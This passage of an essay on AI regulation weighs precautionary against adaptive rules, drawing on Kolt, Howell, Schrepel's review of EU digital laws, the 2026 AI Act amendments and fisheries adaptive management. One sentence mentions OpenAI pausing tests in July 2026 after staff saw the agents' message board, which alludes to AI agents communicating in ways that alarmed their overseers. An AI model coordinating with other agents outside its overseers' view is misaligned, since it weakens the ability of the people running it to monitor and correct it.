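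The example also assumes that the official decides once and for all. If she waits three months to see whether the threat is real, she suffers at most 8 units of harm and saves 15 in precautions. Waiting is then better even if the threat turns out to be real, provided she can still stop it. After five months, waiting is worse if the threat is real, because the harm has reached 32 and she has saved only 25. Kolt and colleagues' comparison with pandemics is mainly about whether the threat can still be stopped, since closing a border does little once the disease is inside.

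Two further assumptions favour precaution, namely that harm keeps doubling and that the cost of precautions doesn't compound. Harm can't double forever, because a fraud runs out of victims. If it levelled off at 50 units, a year of precautions at 60 would not be worth the money. The cost of precautions may also compound, since a rule that delays a research tool also delays the discoveries that would have built on it. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) describes regulation, like the technologies it governs, as a bundle of reduced risks and new harms.

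Kolt and colleagues accept some of this. They say the argument applies only where a threat would probably spread quickly and exponentially, treat the connections between AI systems and other systems as a central consideration, and leave the study of particular cases to later work. This conditional position is reasonable, but a regulator can't apply it until somebody has measured how the threat grows.

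### The same premises, different policies

Howell starts from nearly the same description of AI as Kolt and colleagues. She writes that nobody can easily predict the behaviour of the whole AI ecosystem or break it into separate parts. She points out that EU rules and the US rules for government agencies deal almost entirely with dangers officials have already identified, so people should expect surprises. Kolt and colleagues would agree, and conclude that regulators should be ready to step in sooner.

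To argue that surprises justify lighter regulation, Howell must also assume that developers will notice and correct problems faster than regulators would. This is plausible for a chatbot that gives wrong answers, because customers complain. That assumption was false for OpenAI's tests in July 2026, which the company resumed after its staff had seen the agents' message board. Kolt and colleagues must instead assume that an official with little evidence will choose a measure that helps. LaForge and colleagues warn that policymakers may panic about a new AI ability and regulate it in a way that locks in something more dangerous.

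The two sides could settle part of this disagreement by measuring how quickly developers correct faults without being told to, and how quickly the harm from those faults grows. Such a study would matter less to Sanyal and colleagues. They call themselves "agnostic to risk assessment", so no finding about the size of a risk would lead them to remove a partition.

Other writers draw different lessons. Judge and Elahi, in *Regulation fit-for-complexity*, argue that laws need predictable causes and provable responsibility, which complex systems don't provide. They expect regulators to use formal powers more selectively and to rely more on influence, coalitions and shared data. Paz (2025), in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, proposes simulating how people would respond to a rule before adopting it, which is a form of planning. Wildavsky favoured resilience because he distrusted prediction.

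One of Judge and Elahi's cases shows how a single event can support more than one policy. In August 2019 lightning struck the British electricity network. The network's protections worked as intended and cut off more than a million customers for about 45 minutes. The power cut also tripped the control systems of 60 commuter trains, half of which would not restart until a technician arrived. Railway companies cancelled 371 services, and major London stations closed for hours on a Friday afternoon. Judge and Elahi use the case to show how risks cross the boundaries between sectors, which suggests that regulators should watch those boundaries together. An engineer might simply require trains that their drivers can restart, which is a form of planned control. Both measures seem sensible.

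LaForge and colleagues themselves leave open whether complexity thinking can point to specific strategies and tools. It does count against some policies, such as approving a product once and never reviewing it, or treating a list of known dangers as complete. It also favours measures that are useful under many forecasts, such as collecting incident reports and keeping some staff free for surprises, but few planners oppose these measures. Complexity does not determine how strict a rule should be, which depends on how fast harm grows, whether anyone can reverse it, what the rule costs and how people weigh that against the benefits.

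### How adaptive are the EU's digital laws?

Thibault Schrepel, a law professor in Amsterdam, has examined whether existing laws can adapt in the way complexity writers recommend. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (Schrepel, 2025) assesses eight EU digital laws from 2022 to 2024, including the AI Act, against fourteen criteria. The criteria fall into four groups that follow the steps of a revision: what data officials must collect about a law's effects, what prompts a review, which parts of the law can change and by what procedure, and who learns from experience and who can propose a change.

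About three quarters of the laws require officials to collect some data on their effects. Only the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, requires real-time monitoring, and it does so only for the largest platforms. Two of the eight laws require reports in a form that computers can process. Six use phrases such as "where appropriate", which let officials avoid acting on a review. Only the European Commission can start a revision of any of the eight. In Schrepel's view, the resulting system detects problems but does not respond to them.

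The AI Act does better than most on some criteria. The Commission must review its bans and its list of high-risk uses every year, and its governance system every four years. An AI Board can recommend amendments, and Schrepel calls the Act's institutions the most sophisticated of the eight for learning from experience. But he considers even an annual review far too slow, as it would be for a problem that doubles every few months. He also objects that the Commission may propose changes after a technological breakthrough but doesn't have to. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) cites Schrepel for the more favorable view that the Act is potentially among the most adaptive of the EU's digital laws. It lists codes of practice, sandboxes and tests in real conditions among the Act's means of learning. The two views are compatible if the other laws are even more rigid.

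Article 7(3) of the AI Act lets the Commission remove a use from the high-risk list if it no longer poses a significant risk and removing it doesn't lower the overall level of protection, so Schrepel is wrong that the Commission can only add uses. His finding about the Commission's monopoly is correct, but it is weak evidence of how legislators designed these particular laws, because the EU's treaties give the Commission nearly all power to propose legislation.

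The scoring is also limited to what a law permits or requires on paper, and even a well-designed review clause is useless if the agency has no staff to carry it out. The criteria come from the theory that laws ought to adapt, so a high score can't show that adaptive laws work better. Testing that would require comparing the scores with results, such as how long each law took to correct a known fault.

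The 2026 amendments to the AI Act provide one such case. The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), and the changes took effect on 27 July 2026. They appeared in the EU's Official Journal nine days before the 2 August deadline, which Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* calls the very last minute. Schrepel had written that full legislative procedures take years, but this one took about eight months. The amendments tightened the law as well as relaxing it. From 2 December 2026, the Act will ban AI systems that generate depictions of child sexual abuse or intimate images of people without their consent, according to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator. The National Law Review (2026) warns companies not to treat the amendments as a general pause.

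So the EU can revise the Act faster than Schrepel expected. But it did not revise it in the way he recommends, because the high-risk rules had not yet had any effects to measure. According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, the EU postponed them so that technical standards, guidelines and national authorities would be ready first. The original timetable had been too optimistic, which is a common failure of planning. Two weeks before the Commission's proposal, Schrepel had argued in The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union’s AI Act* (2025) that a pause would not help if it merely delayed rigid rules. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now start sixteen months later than planned, so evidence of how they work will also come sixteen months later. The new bans look more like a response to experience, since people had been making such images with AI for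 years.

### What happened in fisheries and ecology

Kolt and colleagues want AI regulators to learn from adaptive management, which ecologists developed for fisheries, forests and rivers. The approach has a record of more than forty years. The ecologist C. S. Holling and his colleagues set it out in *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978), and the fisheries scientist Carl Walters developed it further.

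Adaptive management is stricter than changing a policy when it fails. Managers write down competing explanations of how a system works and choose actions whose results will help to tell them apart. They then monitor what happens and change the weight they give to each explanation. Suppose two models of a fish stock start out equally credible, and the next survey gives a result that was three times as likely under the first as under the second. The weight on the first model rises to

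(0.5 × 3) / (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) = 75 per cent.

Few managers have got as far as running an experiment. In *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems* (1997), Walters reviewed 25 planning exercises he had taken part in. Seven led to large experiments, and he considered only two of those well designed. Most of the others disappeared without a visible result or got stuck endlessly refining their models. In *Is adaptive management helping to solve fisheries problems?* (2007), he counted more than 100 attempts and called most of them failures because no experiment took place. He blamed a lack of money for monitoring, decision makers who would not admit uncertainty, and a shortage of people willing to do the hard work of running a programme.

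*Adaptive management of biological systems* (Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer, 2013) found the same scarcity in the scientific literature. The search found 1,336 articles, and in 61 of them researchers claimed to put adaptive management into practice. Those 61 articles described 54 projects, of which only 13 had published monitoring data. Agencies may adapt without writing journal articles about it, so the true number is probably higher.

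These reviews mostly show that institutions fail to carry out adaptive management, and they contain much less evidence about how well it works when institutions do carry it out. A government that adopted adaptive rules for AI could easily repeat this failure by passing the review clause and never funding the monitoring.

The regulation of duck hunting in the United States is among the best-known successes of adaptive management. The US Fish and Wildlife Service has used it since 1995 to set hunting rules for mallards. It began with four models of the population, which differed over whether hunting adds to natural deaths or partly replaces them, and over how strongly breeding declines when ducks are numerous. Each year officials compare the models' predictions with a survey and give more weight to the models that predicted better. They then choose from a few packages of season lengths and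 bag limits. Officials fixed the models, the packages and the method of revision in advance, so the programme adapts every year by following a plan.

An AI regulator would have some advantages over the duck managers, because companies' computers already record much of what AI systems do and results can arrive in days instead of once a year. But companies, unlike ducks, can hire lawyers and change their behaviour to influence what the regulator measures. Ecologists can also leave one area alone for comparison, which is harder when a developer releases a model everywhere on the same day. A regulator could create a comparison by introducing a new rule for some randomly chosen firms six months before others, though the firms that had to comply first would probably object.

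### Who decides when a rule changes

Companies and citizens need to know what the law requires, and frequent revisions make that harder. A small firm may have just adapted its product to one version of a rule when the next arrives. Schrepel proposes making the process of change predictable. A law would state which measurements lead to a review, such as the number of reported incidents or the compliance costs of small companies, so everyone could see a revision coming. Lucas's argument that people can plan around a stable rule supports this, because a fixed procedure for changing the rules is itself a stable rule.

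Kolt and colleagues, by contrast, think it may be an advantage that current AI frameworks don't specify what information would lead to a change, since no list can anticipate every contingency. Officials with broad discretion can respond to a danger that nobody thought to measure, but they can also ignore one, and a court will find it hard to say that they broke the law.

Schrepel's triggers have a different weakness, which is that companies can manipulate the measures they depend on (an example of Goodhart's law). Suppose a law requires a review after 100 reported incidents in a year, and companies expect the review to make the law stricter. If 150 incidents occur but companies report only 90, no review takes place. A regulator could reduce this problem by counting incidents from sources that the companies don't control, such as court cases or hospital records. Combining fixed triggers with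 a power to start reviews for other reasons would cover more cases than either alone, though officials might still use that power too rarely.

A law that is easy to revise is also easy to abolish. Kolt and colleagues cite President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI safety as an example of an adaptable framework, because a president can modify or revoke such an order. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The change came quickly after an election and did not depend on evidence about the order's effects. People with the power to change flexible rules can do so whether or not they have learned anything about how well the rules work.

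Judge and Elahi's list of the established weaknesses of regulation includes vested interests and the gap between what companies and regulators know. Adaptive rules may make both worse. Each revision gives companies another chance to lobby, and a large company can afford to attend every consultation, while a charity or a small competitor can't. The regulator also depends more on the companies, because they hold most of the data it is supposed to learn from. Schrepel would let national authorities, as well as the Commission, start reviews. This would make it harder for companies to block a review by winning over one institution, but it would also give them more institutions to ask for a review.

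Rigid laws are also open to lobbying, since companies can influence a law before it passes and then benefit from it for decades. To find out whether rigid or adaptive laws are more vulnerable, researchers would need a public record of each revision, including who asked for it, what evidence they gave and what changed. They could then check how often rules changed after new evidence of harm and how often after a company complained.
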